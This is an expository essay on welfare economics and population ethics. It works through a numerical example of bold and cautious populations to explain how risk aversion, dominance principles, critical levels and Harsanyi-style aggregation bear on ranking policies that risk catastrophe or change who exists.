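# Risk Aversion in the Social Evaluation of Catastrophic Risks Across Populations

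## What the evaluator has to decide

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well off they leave the people they affect. For a long time economists did this as though the results were known in advance. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that uncertainty plays no part in the field's classical theorems. Evaluating policies that bear on catastrophes has to account for uncertainty, because a government that licenses dangerous research or builds a city behind a sea wall is choosing among risks, and people differ in their attitudes to risk.

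Risk aversion is the willingness to accept less on average in return for more safety. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) cite empirical work showing that it varies widely between people, and they say the common practice of giving everyone in an economic model the same attitude to risk is unrealistic. Whole populations can differ too. Suppose two populations face the same danger, with the same probability and the same losses if it strikes, but the members of one are more risk averse. An evaluator has to decide whether that difference should change how they rank the danger.

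A plain "yes" could mean that the more fearful population is worse off, that its members have a stronger claim on scarce help, or that a society containing them ought to do more to avoid the danger. An evaluator can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion. Distinguishing them takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Two policies and twenty people

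A state of the world is one complete way things could turn out, and each state has a probability. A prospect lists, for each state, who exists and how well off each person is. For the evaluator, choosing a policy means choosing a prospect.

In this example, the evaluator must choose between two policies for a population of twenty. Each person's consumption is measured in multiples of subsistence, so 1 is bare subsistence. "Hold" keeps things as they are. "Advance" will probably make everyone rich but may ruin them all.

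| | Good state (probability 0.8) | Bad state (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | everyone has 2 | everyone has 2 |
| Advance | everyone has 8 | everyone has 0.25 |

All twenty survive the bad state. Subsistence here is a standard of living, not a biological limit, so a person can survive, miserably, at a quarter of it.

On average Advance gives each person 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 6.45, more than three times what Hold gives, so anyone who cared only about averages would choose it. To describe people who also care about other things, economists use a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, or VNM utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without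 Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the numbers come from with an example about fruit. A person's favourite, a banana, gets 1, and her least favourite, a coconut, gets 0. If she finds a strawberry exactly as good as a 70% chance of the banana and a 30% chance of the coconut, the strawberry gets 0.7.

When the outcomes are amounts of consumption, the curvature of the function expresses risk aversion. The usual measure is relative risk aversion, which at consumption c is

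R(c) = −c × u″(c) / u′(c),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ the rate at which that slope changes. A value of 0 means indifference to risk, and higher values mean more caution. Seven of the twenty people have logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, for which R is 1 at every level of consumption. Call them the bolder group. The other thirteen, the cautious group, have u(c) = −1/c, for which R is always 2. (The negative numbers are harmless. Utility still rises with consumption, from −4 at a quarter of subsistence to −0.125 at eight times subsistence.)

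The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure level of consumption that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For the bolder group, the expected utility of Advance is

0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln 0.25 = ln 4,

so the certainty equivalent is 4. Logarithmic utility counts doublings: measured from Hold, Advance offers two doublings with probability 0.8 and three halvings with probability 0.2, which nets out at one doubling. For the cautious group it is

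0.8 × (−1/8) + 0.2 × (−1/0.25) = −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9,

and the sure consumption with utility −0.9 is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Hold is worth 2 to everybody. So the seven want Advance and the thirteen want Hold, though all of them have the same facts and the same probabilities in front of them.

The gap between the groups is wider than "1" and "2" might suggest. A bolder person would accept Advance at any chance of ruin below 40%, but a cautious one would accept it only below about 9.7%. A larger prize would not change the cautious person's mind. Even if the payoff in the good state rose from 8 to a million, their certainty equivalent would stay below 1.25, because −1/c is always negative and the bad state alone contributes −0.8 to expected utility.

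Economists call a judgement ex ante if it concerns prospects before the risk resolves, and ex post if it concerns outcomes afterwards. The twenty people disagree only ex ante. Ex post, everyone would rather have had Advance if the good state occurred and Hold if the bad state occurred. No one could tell from consumption alone who had belonged to which group.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The evaluator has to combine seven votes for Advance with thirteen for Hold, and counting heads would ignore how much each person has at stake. The standard method goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) from three assumptions that look very weak. The first two are that each individual ranks prospects by expected utility and that the evaluator does too. The third is that the evaluator respects ex ante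 Pareto, which means that a prospect is socially better if every affected person prefers it before the risk resolves, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two prospects if everyone else is. In the strong form that Mongin and Pivato use, a prospect is socially better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

From these assumptions it follows that the evaluator must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected VNM utilities. In symbols, for any prospect p,

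W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, each weight aᵢ is positive, and b is a constant that never affects the ranking.

It is not obvious why unanimity should produce addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the most accessible explanation. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both put coconuts last. Toss a fair coin. In one prospect, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, Bob has an even chance of a strawberry either way, and so both are indifferent. By ex ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good. But the evaluator also ranks by expected utility. If V stands for the evaluator's utility, then

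½ V(apple, strawberry) + ½ V(coconut, coconut) = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry).

If two coconuts have a value of zero, the halves cancel, and the value of Ann's apple together with Bob's strawberry equals the value of the apple alone plus the value of the strawberry alone. Applying ex ante Pareto again shows that each of those two values equals the utility of the person who gets the fruit, multiplied by that person's weight.

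The argument requires the evaluator to be indifferent between two coin-toss prospects. In one, Ann and Bob win or lose together, while in the other, exactly one of them is certain to lose. People who think a common disaster is worse than the same losses spread out will want to reject this indifference.

The weights are the more immediate difficulty. A VNM function has no natural unit or zero, since multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the choices it describes. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) contrasts classical utilitarianism, which counts everybody's utility equally, with Harsanyi's assumptions, which yield only some set of weights. The economist Amartya Sen objected that those weights depend on which utility functions one starts with. Mongin answered this objection by restating the theorem so that one set of weights applies to every combination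 of utility functions, but somebody still has to supply utility numbers that mean the same thing for different people.

In the running example, the choice of utility scale determines whether Hold or Advance wins. With utilities as written above, each bolder person gains 0.693 from a move from Hold to Advance, and each cautious person loses 0.4. The seven gains total 4.85 and the thirteen losses total 5.2, so Hold wins. If we instead write the cautious group's utility as −0.9/c, nobody's choices change, but the losses shrink to 4.68 and Advance wins. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the evaluator adds up people's utilities, but the theorem leaves each person's utility scale open.

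Sen also questioned what the numbers measure. If a person prefers $500 for sure to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her VNM utilities satisfy U(500) − U(0) > U(1000) − U(500). As Mongin and Pivato explain, this inequality only restates her choice and does not show that the first $500 does her more good than the second. Where U is positive, its cube ranks all her options in the same order but could reverse the inequality. They do not think this defeats Harsanyi's project, because later authors have found extra assumptions under which VNM utility does measure strength of preference, and each set of assumptions has to be judged on its merits. Hosoya is warier. In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), he proves that when Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem about the intensity of improvements both hold in the same society, the two kinds of utility must coincide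 for every individual. He concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, since the two ideas seem unrelated.

The theorem also requires that everyone use the same probabilities. Economists call that situation "risk" and use "uncertainty" when each person has their own probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that the assumptions conflict under uncertainty. If two people have different utilities, agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, and the evaluator respects their unanimous preferences, then their probabilities must be identical. This condition is easy to meet for a roulette wheel but demanding for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the twenty people in the example meet it only because the example assumes they do.

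### Priority, welfare and caution

Imagine now two separate populations of twenty, one made up entirely of bolder people and the other entirely of cautious people.

The evaluator has to decide which policy each population should adopt, and so how cautious society itself should be. In the uniform case this is easy because each population is unanimous. An evaluator who accepts ex ante Pareto picks Advance for the bolder population and Hold for the cautious one. Mixed populations are harder. Fleurbaey and Zuber report earlier results by Mazzocco and by Jouini, Napp and Nocetti showing that replacing a member with a more risk-averse person can, counterintuitively, fail to make a group more cautious, even in a group of two people who each have constant relative risk aversion. An evaluator might separately hold that society should be more cautious about common disasters than any of its members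 are about their own lives.

Suppose next that both populations must live under Advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* counts the cautious people as worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber treat risk aversion as a burden because a more cautious person always has a lower certainty equivalent and would give up more consumption to be rid of the risk. Here the certainty equivalents are 1.11 for the cautious population and 4 for the other. A year earlier, their paper *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2020) had suggested the opposite view. A cautious person may simply reason from different considerations when she faces a gamble, thinking of threats where others think of opportunities, and it is not clear that this makes the gamble any worse for her. It is also hard to say in which state the cautious bear the burden, since both populations consume 8 in the good state and 0.25 in the bad one. An evaluator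 who counts the cautious as worse off must either find them worse off in at least one of those states, despite equal consumption, or believe in a loss that occurs in neither.

Finally, suppose a relief agency has a small amount of extra consumption to hand out and must decide who gets it. This is a question of priority, and in a utilitarian sum it depends on the slope of each person's utility function, which is how much utility a little more consumption would add. With the functions as written, the slope is 1/c for the bolder and 1/c² for the cautious. In the bad state the slopes are 4 and 16, so the cautious go first. In the good state they are 0.125 and about 0.016, so the bolder go first. Rescaling the functions changes the level of consumption at which the order flips, but for people like these there is always such a level.

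So a worse-off person can still have the weaker claim. Fleurbaey and Zuber discuss the case of chronic illness, which some evidence suggests makes people more averse to income risk. If it does, then under their own version of utilitarianism, sick people above the poverty line should get incomplete coverage of their health costs, and those below it more than full coverage. They concede that imposing a loss of consumption on top of the illness seems harsh, and add that most utilitarian rules have the same problem at high incomes, whatever scale the rules use.

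The height of a utility function, unlike its slope, does not matter if the same people exist whatever happens. Adding 100 to every cautious person's utility, for example, raises the totals for Hold and Advance equally. Height matters when an evaluator compares populations with different members or assesses a policy that changes who will exist, and evaluating catastrophic risk involves both.

### When the bad state leaves nobody

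The bad state of Advance is a terrible but survivable catastrophe. It is an ordinary entry in the table because twenty people exist in it, each with a level of consumption and a utility function that assigns a number to that level. In a state where extinction occurs, the people alive at the time die early, and the evaluator can record that as a loss to them. But the people who would have lived afterwards never exist in that state, so they have no consumption or preferences there, and no certainty equivalent for a gamble that includes it.

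Fleurbaey and Zuber allow the population to vary from state to state and define each individual's preferences only over the states in which she exists. But they assume throughout that at least one person is alive, so their framework does not cover states with nobody in them.

To compare a populated state with an empty one, the evaluator has to fix a critical level, the level of well-being or consumption at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. The preferences of the seven and the thirteen over Hold and Advance do not determine this level. Entering zero consumption for everyone missing from the empty state would not solve the problem. Both ln c and −1/c fall without limit as c approaches zero, so any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would have a certainty equivalent of zero for both the bolder and the cautious, and the calculation would no longer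 distinguish between them. Zero consumption also describes someone who starves, whose life goes terribly, rather than someone who never exists and so has no life at all.

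## Setting out who exists in which state, and applying the dominance principles

Zero is the wrong entry for someone who never exists, so a prospect's table needs another mark. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, use the Greek letter Ω. It stands for absence and has no value, so an evaluator can't add it to a total, include it in an average, or judge it better or worse than a quarter of subsistence.

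Adding one more person to the running example shows how the mark works. Suppose a child will be born in either state under Hold. Under Advance, she will be born only in the good state, because people in the bad state will be too poor to have children.

| | Good state (probability 0.8) | Bad state (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: each of the twenty | 2 | 2 |
| Hold: the child | 2 | 2 |
| Advance: each of the twenty | 8 | 0.25 |
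| Advance: the child | 8 | Ω |

A person is necessary under a prospect if she exists in every state, and contingent if she exists in only some. The twenty are necessary under both policies, while the child is necessary under Hold and contingent under Advance. Picturing the necessary people as those already alive may help, though the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

The table is based on the assumption that the child in the Hold row is the same person as the child in the Advance row. As Gustafsson and colleagues point out, nearly everyone who works in Harsanyi's tradition assumes that the same person can exist in different states. Gustafsson and colleagues, like Fleurbaey and Zuber, require every state to have at least one person alive.

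Their entries are levels of lifetime well-being. Consumption can stand in for well-being as long as a comparison uses only the order of each person's levels, because all twenty people prefer more consumption to less. Dominance uses only that order, so it avoids the problem of utility scales that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

### Comparisons that need no weights

Statewise dominance is the simplest dominance principle. The evaluator compares the prospects' outcomes one state at a time, as if each outcome were certain. If one prospect's outcome is at least as good in every state, that prospect is at least as good overall, and if its outcome is also better in some state, it is better overall. Suppose engineers raise the outcome of Advance in its bad state from 0.25 to 0.5 and change nothing else. The new version is better than the original, and the evaluator can see this without knowing how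 risk averse anybody is.

Statewise dominance can't rank Hold against Advance, since Advance is better in one state and Hold in the other. Stochastic dominance can rank more pairs of prospects because it ignores which state a result occurs in. One prospect stochastically dominates another for a given person if, for every level of well-being, it gives her at least as high a chance of exceeding that level, and for some level a higher chance.

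When all states are equally probable, one prospect dominates another if the evaluator can rearrange its states so that the person does at least as well in every state as under the other prospect, and better in some state. When the probabilities are unequal fractions, Gustafsson and colleagues cut the states into equally probable pieces, so the good state here becomes four states with a probability of 0.2 each. The next table does this for the twenty, leaving out the child, and adds a third policy. "Detour" reaches the same riches through a different technology, which fails in a different state and does less damage when it fails.

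| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advance | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Detour doesn't dominate Advance statewise, because it is far worse in state 1. But if we swap Detour's outcomes in states 1 and 5, it matches Advance in four states and beats it in the remaining one. Detour therefore stochastically dominates Advance for each of the twenty. Both groups prefer it, as would anyone else who maximises expected utility and prefers more to less.

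Dominance does not rank Hold against Advance. Hold is more likely to exceed 1 (probability 1, against 0.8), and Advance is more likely to exceed 4 (0.8, against 0). Whenever neither prospect dominates, some attitudes to risk favour one and some favour the other, so the ranking depends on risk aversion.

Gustafsson and colleagues turn this into a principle for society, called individual stochastic dominance. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody in terms of stochastic dominance, it is at least as good socially, and it is socially better if it also dominates for at least one person. This is a weaker version of ex ante Pareto. It doesn't require people to maximise expected utility, and it allows them to give extra weight to their worst outcomes. The evaluator must follow people's preferences only where stochastic dominance determines them. If all twenty were bold and wanted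 Advance, individual stochastic dominance would not require the evaluator to choose it, although ex ante Pareto would.

### Ann, Bob and the average

As stated, individual stochastic dominance covers only people who exist in every state. Extending it to contingent people is awkward because someone with no level of well-being in some states has no ordinary expectation of well-being. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, avoid this problem with an example that has two equally probable states and a contingent person with nothing at stake.

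| | f: Ann | f: Bob | g: Ann | g: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| State 2 | Ω | 7 | Ω | 1 |

Ann exists only in state 1, at level 1, under both prospects. Bob is certain to exist, with an even chance of level 1 or 7 under f and of level 1 or 9 under g. For him, g stochastically dominates f, so g is better for him however risk averse he is. Since the choice affects only Bob, it is hard to see how g could be worse overall.

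Several well-known rules nonetheless rank f higher.

| Rule | f | g | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average well-being | 4 | 3 | f |
| Expected well-being of the worst-off person alive | 4 | 1 | f |
| Lowest total in any state | 2 | 1 | f |
| Expected total well-being | 4.5 | 5.5 | g |

The average gives the wrong ranking because Ann's presence dilutes Bob's gain. Moving from f to g gives Bob 8 more in state 1, but Ann also exists there, so the average rises by only 4. He loses 6 in state 2, where he is alone, so the average falls by the full 6. Gustafsson and Spears add that f would still have the higher expected average if g also raised Ann from 1 to 2, which would make g better for both Ann and Bob.

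The third rule in the table, maximin over state totals, represents an extremely cautious society. It adds up well-being within each state and ranks prospects by their lowest total. Here it ranks f higher only because Ann's well-being of 1 raises the total in the state where Bob does badly.

Expected total well-being ranks the prospects as Bob would. Subtracting a critical level for every person alive does not change this ranking, because f and g have the same people in each state, so the subtraction lowers both expected totals by the same amount.

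Defenders of averaging have replies to two older objections. The first is that adding a few miserable people can lower the average less than adding many moderately happy ones, so averaging can favour adding the miserable people. A defender can reply that no life has negative well-being. The second is that averaging makes the value of a new life today depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. A defender can accept that it does. Neither reply works against the Ann and Bob table, where every well-being level is positive and Ann's position is the same under both prospects.

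One might try to rescue the average by changing the order of operations. Ex ante averaging first works out each person's expected well-being given that she exists, and then averages over people. In the table above it gives 2.5 for f and 3 for g, which is the right order. But Gustafsson and Spears show that it violates statewise dominance in this case, where again the states are equally probable:

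| | A: Ann | A: Bob | B: Ann | B: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Ω |
| State 2 | Ω | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The average is higher under B in both states, at 6 against 5 in state 1 and 2 against 1 in state 2. Yet ex ante averaging gives 4 to A and 3 to B. Ann's conditional expectation falls from 5 to 4 under B, although she is better off in state 1 and also exists in state 2. So averaging within states violates individual dominance, and averaging people's expectations violates statewise dominance.

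Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber generalise the lesson of Ann and Bob in an axiom they call correlated stochastic dominance for sure individuals. It applies to a pair of prospects when three conditions hold:

- Each person exists in the same states under both prospects.
- Each contingent person has one level of well-being wherever she exists, and it is the same under both prospects.
- A single rearrangement of the states makes every necessary person at least as well off under f as under g, state by state.

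Then f is at least as good as g, and it is better if some necessary person is strictly better off in some state after the rearrangement. "Correlated" refers to the last condition, under which everybody's states must move together. (The axiom gives the verdict for g in the Ann and Bob table once the labels f and g trade places.)

### From dominance to separability

Statewise dominance and individual stochastic dominance together imply separability, which means that how the evaluator ranks two distributions among some of the people can't depend on how well off everyone else is. Although neither principle is stated in terms of addition, separability is most of what is needed to show that the evaluator ranks distributions by a sum.

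The proof needs only three prospects. Consider two distributions of consumption among the seven bolder people. "Level" gives each of them 3, and "Split" gives one 10 and the other six 2 each. Suppose an evaluator prefers Level when the thirteen cautious people have 2 each, and Split when they have 8 each, perhaps because she thinks inequality matters less in a rich society. We can now put her preferences into a table with two equally probable states.

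| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the thirteen have 2) | Level | Split | Level |
| State 2 (the thirteen have 8) | Level | Level | Split |

In state 2, f and g are the same, and in state 1 she prefers Level, so f is better than g by statewise dominance. In state 1, h and f are the same, and in state 2 she prefers Split, so h is better than f. It follows that h is better than g.

But every person faces the same gamble under g as under h. Each of the seven has an even chance of getting their share in Level or their share in Split. Each of the thirteen has 2 in state 1 and 8 in state 2 under both. Individual stochastic dominance therefore makes g and h equally good, which contradicts the previous step. So the evaluator must give up at least one of her two preferences or one of the two principles. The proof also works with more than two states, provided that the three prospects are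 identical in the additional states.

The step from g to h swaps the seven people's levels between states and leaves those of the thirteen bystanders unchanged. If all twenty were certain to exist, the correlated axiom would not allow this, because it requires the same rearrangement for everyone. It does allow the step if the bystanders are contingent. Suppose the thirteen with 2 exist only in state 1, and the thirteen with 8 are different people who exist only in state 2. The seven are then the only necessary people, and their levels all swap together, while each bystander keeps the same level in the same state. The contradiction follows as before. A further comparison, using a third set of bystanders with no members from either group, extends the result to cases where the same thirteen appear at two different levels.

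So contingent people make this proof easier, though they complicate evaluation in other ways. Including them also extends separability to questions of existence, since the ranking of Level and Split can't depend on which other people exist. In an earlier version of the paper, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber's *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, the bystanders exist in one state and nobody replaces them in the others. In that version, the ranking doesn't even depend on whether there are any bystanders. An evaluator who accepts the result can compare two policies for the living without first finding out how well off people were in ancient Egypt.

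### The two theorems

Gustafsson and colleagues add a few assumptions to separability and derive one theorem for a fixed population of at least three people and another for populations that vary.

| Assumption | Fixed population | Variable population |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can rank any two certain outcomes | Yes | Yes, including outcomes with different people |
| Statewise dominance | Yes | Yes |
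| Individual stochastic dominance | Full version | Correlated version, for people certain to exist |
| Continuity (small changes in well-being never cause jumps in the ranking) | Yes | Yes, with the same people |
| Compensation | Yes | No |
| Anonymity | No | Yes |
| A critical level | No | Yes |

In the fixed case, the assumptions hold exactly when the evaluator ranks prospects by

W(f) = (1/m) Σₛ Σᵢ φᵢ(fᵢ(s)),

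where m is the number of equally probable states, fᵢ(s) is person i's well-being in state s, and each φᵢ is a continuous, increasing and unbounded function. In the variable case they hold exactly when the evaluator uses

W(f) = (1/m) Σₛ Σᵢ [φ(fᵢ(s)) − φ(c)],

where the inner sum covers only the people alive in state s, c is the critical level, and the same increasing function φ applies to everybody. Absent people contribute nothing, and so does anyone living exactly at c. If φ is concave, gains to the worse off count for more.

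The conclusion contains an expected value, which is surprising because none of the assumptions involves expected utility. A simplified example with two people and two equally probable states shows where it comes from. Suppose Ann's well-being is 3 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, Bob's is 1 and 4, and separability and continuity have already led the evaluator to add up well-being within each state. The total is 4 in state 1, so the evaluator can replace that outcome with an equally good one in which Ann has 4 and Bob has 0. The total is 6 in state 2, so the evaluator can give Ann 0 and Bob 6 there. By statewise dominance, the resulting prospect is exactly as good as the original. The evaluator can then swap Bob's outcomes between the two states. Bob still faces the same gamble, so by individual stochastic dominance this prospect is just as good. Ann now has 4 and Bob has 6 in state 1, and both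 have 0 in state 2.

The evaluator can treat any rival prospect the same way. All the value is then in state 1, so the evaluator only has to compare two totals, each summed over both original states. Dividing each total by two gives the prospect's expected total. In the variable-population proof, extra people at the critical level replace the zeros.

Compensation is the most questionable assumption in the fixed-population theorem. It requires that a change in one person's well-being can always make up for any gain or loss to everyone else. The utility functions in the running example violate it. If a bolder person falls from 8 to 2, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A cautious person, whose utility function is −1/c, has a utility of −0.5 at 2 and can never rise above 0, so no amount of extra consumption for that one person can offset the loss. The sum of the twenty people's utilities still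 satisfies both dominance principles, but the theorem does not cover it because compensation fails.

The variable-population theorem replaces Compensation with two other assumptions. Under Anonymity, the value of an outcome depends only on the levels of well-being in it, not on who has which. The critical-level assumption requires only that there is some level c such that, when everyone alive is at c, adding another person at c makes things neither better nor worse. The theorem then shows that c stays the same however well off the others are. The critical-level assumption doesn't rule out averaging by itself, since adding a person at c to a population at c leaves the average unchanged. Expected average well-being satisfies every assumption of the theorem except correlated stochastic dominance, so only that axiom excludes it.

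Some philosophers would resist the requirement that the evaluator can rank any two certain outcomes, because they doubt that anyone can know the critical level. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that incomplete rankings usually expose an evaluator to money pumps, sequences of individually acceptable trades that end in a sure loss. They also warn that an evaluator who refused to compare different populations could not call climate mitigation better than severe warming, since different people would exist in each case. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, allow gaps in the ranking. Their evaluator uses a set of social utility functions instead of one, and ranks one prospect above another only if all the functions agree. With a stochastic form of ex ante Pareto, this leads to a generalised utilitarian rule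 that is still additive but has a set of critical levels instead of a single one.

The theorems do not determine the shape of φ. Suppose the entries in the table are consumption. An evaluator who sets φ(c) = ln c for everybody must choose Advance for any population of twenty, even if they are all cautious and want Hold. If the evaluator instead sets φ(c) = −1/c, the choice must be Hold, even if all twenty are bolder and want Advance. Both evaluators satisfy every assumption of the variable-population theorem. To respect people's own attitudes to risk, the entries would have to be something other than consumption, measured on a scale that already takes those attitudes into account.

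### Myerson's equal chances

Many egalitarians reject the idea that only each person's own gamble matters. A 1981 example from the economist Roger Myerson shows why. In it, two states are equally probable, and Ann and Bob exist in both.

| | Equal: Ann | Equal: Bob | Unequal: Ann | Unequal: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 under both prospects, so the prospects are equally good by individual stochastic dominance. But they are certain to end up equal under the first prospect and unequal under the second. An egalitarian may reasonably prefer the first, while somebody who worries most about common disasters may prefer the second, as with the fruit.

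Gustafsson and colleagues accept that their fixed-population theorem conflicts with the egalitarian view, but they defend their variable-population theorem. Turning the equal prospect into the unequal one requires Bob to swap states while Ann does not. The correlated axiom permits only rearrangements that apply to both of them, so it doesn't require indifference between the two prospects. An egalitarian can accept the axiom and still prefer the equal prospect.

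This reply defends the correlated axiom against Myerson's example, but the theorem's final formula still gives Myerson's two prospects the same value, as Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge. The six assumptions together imply this, though no single one does, so a committed egalitarian still has to give one of them up. The likeliest candidate is the correlated axiom, because an egalitarian may object to it in the Ann and Bob table, which is used to motivate it. There, f leaves Ann and Bob equal at 1 in state 1, whereas g puts Bob at 9 and Ann at 1. In an earlier version of their paper, Gustafsson and colleagues concede that an egalitarian might prefer f for that reason and accept a worse gamble for Bob in exchange for equality.

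How serious this is depends on what one thinks of choosing f. That choice gives the only affected person a worse gamble in order to prevent an inequality that makes Ann neither better nor worse off. An egalitarian who is unwilling to make that choice has good reason to accept the axiom. One who is willing can take the theorem as a warning about what the other assumptions imply, a reading the paper allows.

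### Respecting preferences when people exist in the same states

Unlike dominance, a Pareto principle lets the evaluator use the information that the seven are bold and the thirteen cautious, because it depends on each person's whole ranking of gambles. But when some people are contingent, it isn't obvious whose preferences count, or over which states.

Fleurbaey and Zuber limit their principle to cases where each person exists in the same states under both prospects, f and g. In these cases, if everybody who might exist finds f at least as good as g, judging only by the states in which they exist, then f is at least as good socially. If, in addition, somebody strictly prefers f, then f is socially better. They justify the limit by arguing that a person's preferences have moral weight only in states where that person exists.

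Within that limit, the principle can rank policies that the correlated axiom can't. Suppose the twenty are all bold, and the child will be born only in the good state whichever policy the evaluator chooses. She would have 2 under Hold and 8 under Advance. The twenty prefer Advance, which has a certainty equivalent of 4 for them, and so does the child in the one state where she exists. Advance is therefore better by Fleurbaey and Zuber's principle. The correlated axiom doesn't rank the two policies, because the child is contingent and her level differs between them, and because Advance doesn't stochastically dominate Hold for the twenty. But Fleurbaey and Zuber's principle requires a stronger assumption, that everyone maximises expected utility.

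In the original table, the child exists in both states under Hold but only in the good state under Advance. The twenty still prefer Advance, and the child, if she is born under it, has 8 instead of 2. Despite this apparent unanimity, the principle no longer applies, because Fleurbaey and Zuber let a person compare two gambles only over the same set of states, and the child would have to compare a life in one state with a life in two. Comparing her expected well-being given that she exists would repeat the mistake of ex ante averaging, under which Ann's additional life at a lower level counted against B. Here too the evaluator needs a critical level to value the child's existence at twice subsistence in the bad state.

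## Choosing where risk aversion enters

An evaluator who applies one function φ to everybody's consumption sides with either the seven or the thirteen when she picks it. Ex ante Pareto respects both groups, but it gives no ranking when they disagree or when a policy changes who exists. To let people's own risk aversion count in those cases, she has to decide where it enters the calculation. She could include it when she values outcomes, so that a consumption of 8 is worth less to a cautious person than to a bolder one even after the danger has passed, or only when she values a person's gamble. Or she could leave individual attitudes out and be as cautious as she thinks right.

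Evaluators of policies on catastrophic risk must decide where risk aversion enters because they have to compare different populations. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009) define the kind of ranking these comparisons require in *Universal Social Orderings*. It ranks all pairs of an allocation and its recipients' preferences, for any finite population. With such a ranking, an evaluator can compare twenty bolder people who have 2 each with thirty cautious people who have 3 each.

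*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2025) adds risk to these comparisons. It allows for uncertainty about what people will receive, whether they will exist and what they will prefer. Climate policy involves all three kinds of uncertainty, and so does Advance if the child might grow up either bold or cautious. Zuber's *Fair intergenerational decision making* treats uncertainty about future preferences as uncertainty about who will exist. It therefore counts the bold child and the cautious child as two different people, each of whom has an Ω in the states where the other is born.

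In their 2021 working paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber set out to show that no social ordering meets even minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's ex ante preferences. In the version later published under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, they start from this impossibility and concentrate on ways around it.

### How the demands conflict

Two people are enough to produce this kind of conflict if one is more cautious about risk than the other. Suppose social rationality means that the evaluator maximises expected utility, respect for preferences means ex ante Pareto, and fairness means the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Zuber also uses. Under this principle, when no risk is involved, moving a little consumption from a richer person to a poorer one makes things better if it doesn't reverse their positions.

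Harsanyi's theorem implies that an evaluator who meets the first two demands must add up weighted VNM utilities. Whatever the weights, a little extra consumption then adds more to the total if it goes to the cautious person when consumption is low and to the bolder one when it is high, as with the relief agency.

If both weights are 1, and the bolder person consumes 0.5 and the cautious person 0.6, the slopes of their utility functions are 2 and about 2.8. The evaluator can therefore raise total utility by taking from the poorer person and giving to the richer. At consumption levels above 1, the evaluator can instead raise the total by taking from a cautious person and giving to a bolder person who is slightly richer. No choice of weights satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle at every level of consumption.

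Someone might respond by giving up on transfers between rich and poor. But a closely related problem arises without any inequality. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, whose final version appeared in 2022, Fleurbaey and Zuber consider how well off a single person is. They look for a ranking of pairs, each consisting of a gamble (or a sure outcome) and the utility function of the person who faces it. They want the ranking to satisfy three principles:

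- Statewise dominance, applied here to pairs.
- Respect for preferences: for a given utility function, the gamble with the higher expected utility is better.
- Irrelevance of risk attitudes in the absence of risk: if two people rank sure outcomes in the same order, the same sure outcome leaves them equally well off.

No ranking satisfies all three, as the running example shows. A bolder person is indifferent between Advance and a sure consumption of 4, so by respect for preferences she is equally well off with either. Irrelevance implies that a cautious person and a bolder person are equally well off when both have 8, when both have 0.25, and when both have a sure 4. They are therefore equally well off in each state of Advance and, by statewise dominance, under Advance as a whole. Since they are also equally well off with a sure 4, the cautious person is as well off under Advance as with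 a sure 4. But her certainty equivalent for Advance is only 1.11, so by respect for preferences she is strictly better off with the sure 4.

Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that the proof requires little of the second principle, only that risk attitudes matter in at least one case. If a person's attitude to risk makes no difference in any single state, statewise dominance implies that it makes no difference to the evaluation of the gamble, so a single case where it does matter produces the contradiction. They admit that this is unintuitive, since risk attitudes seem relevant precisely when someone trades off one state against another. But the evaluator is ranking a gamble together with an attitude, and changing the attitude changes nothing in any state.

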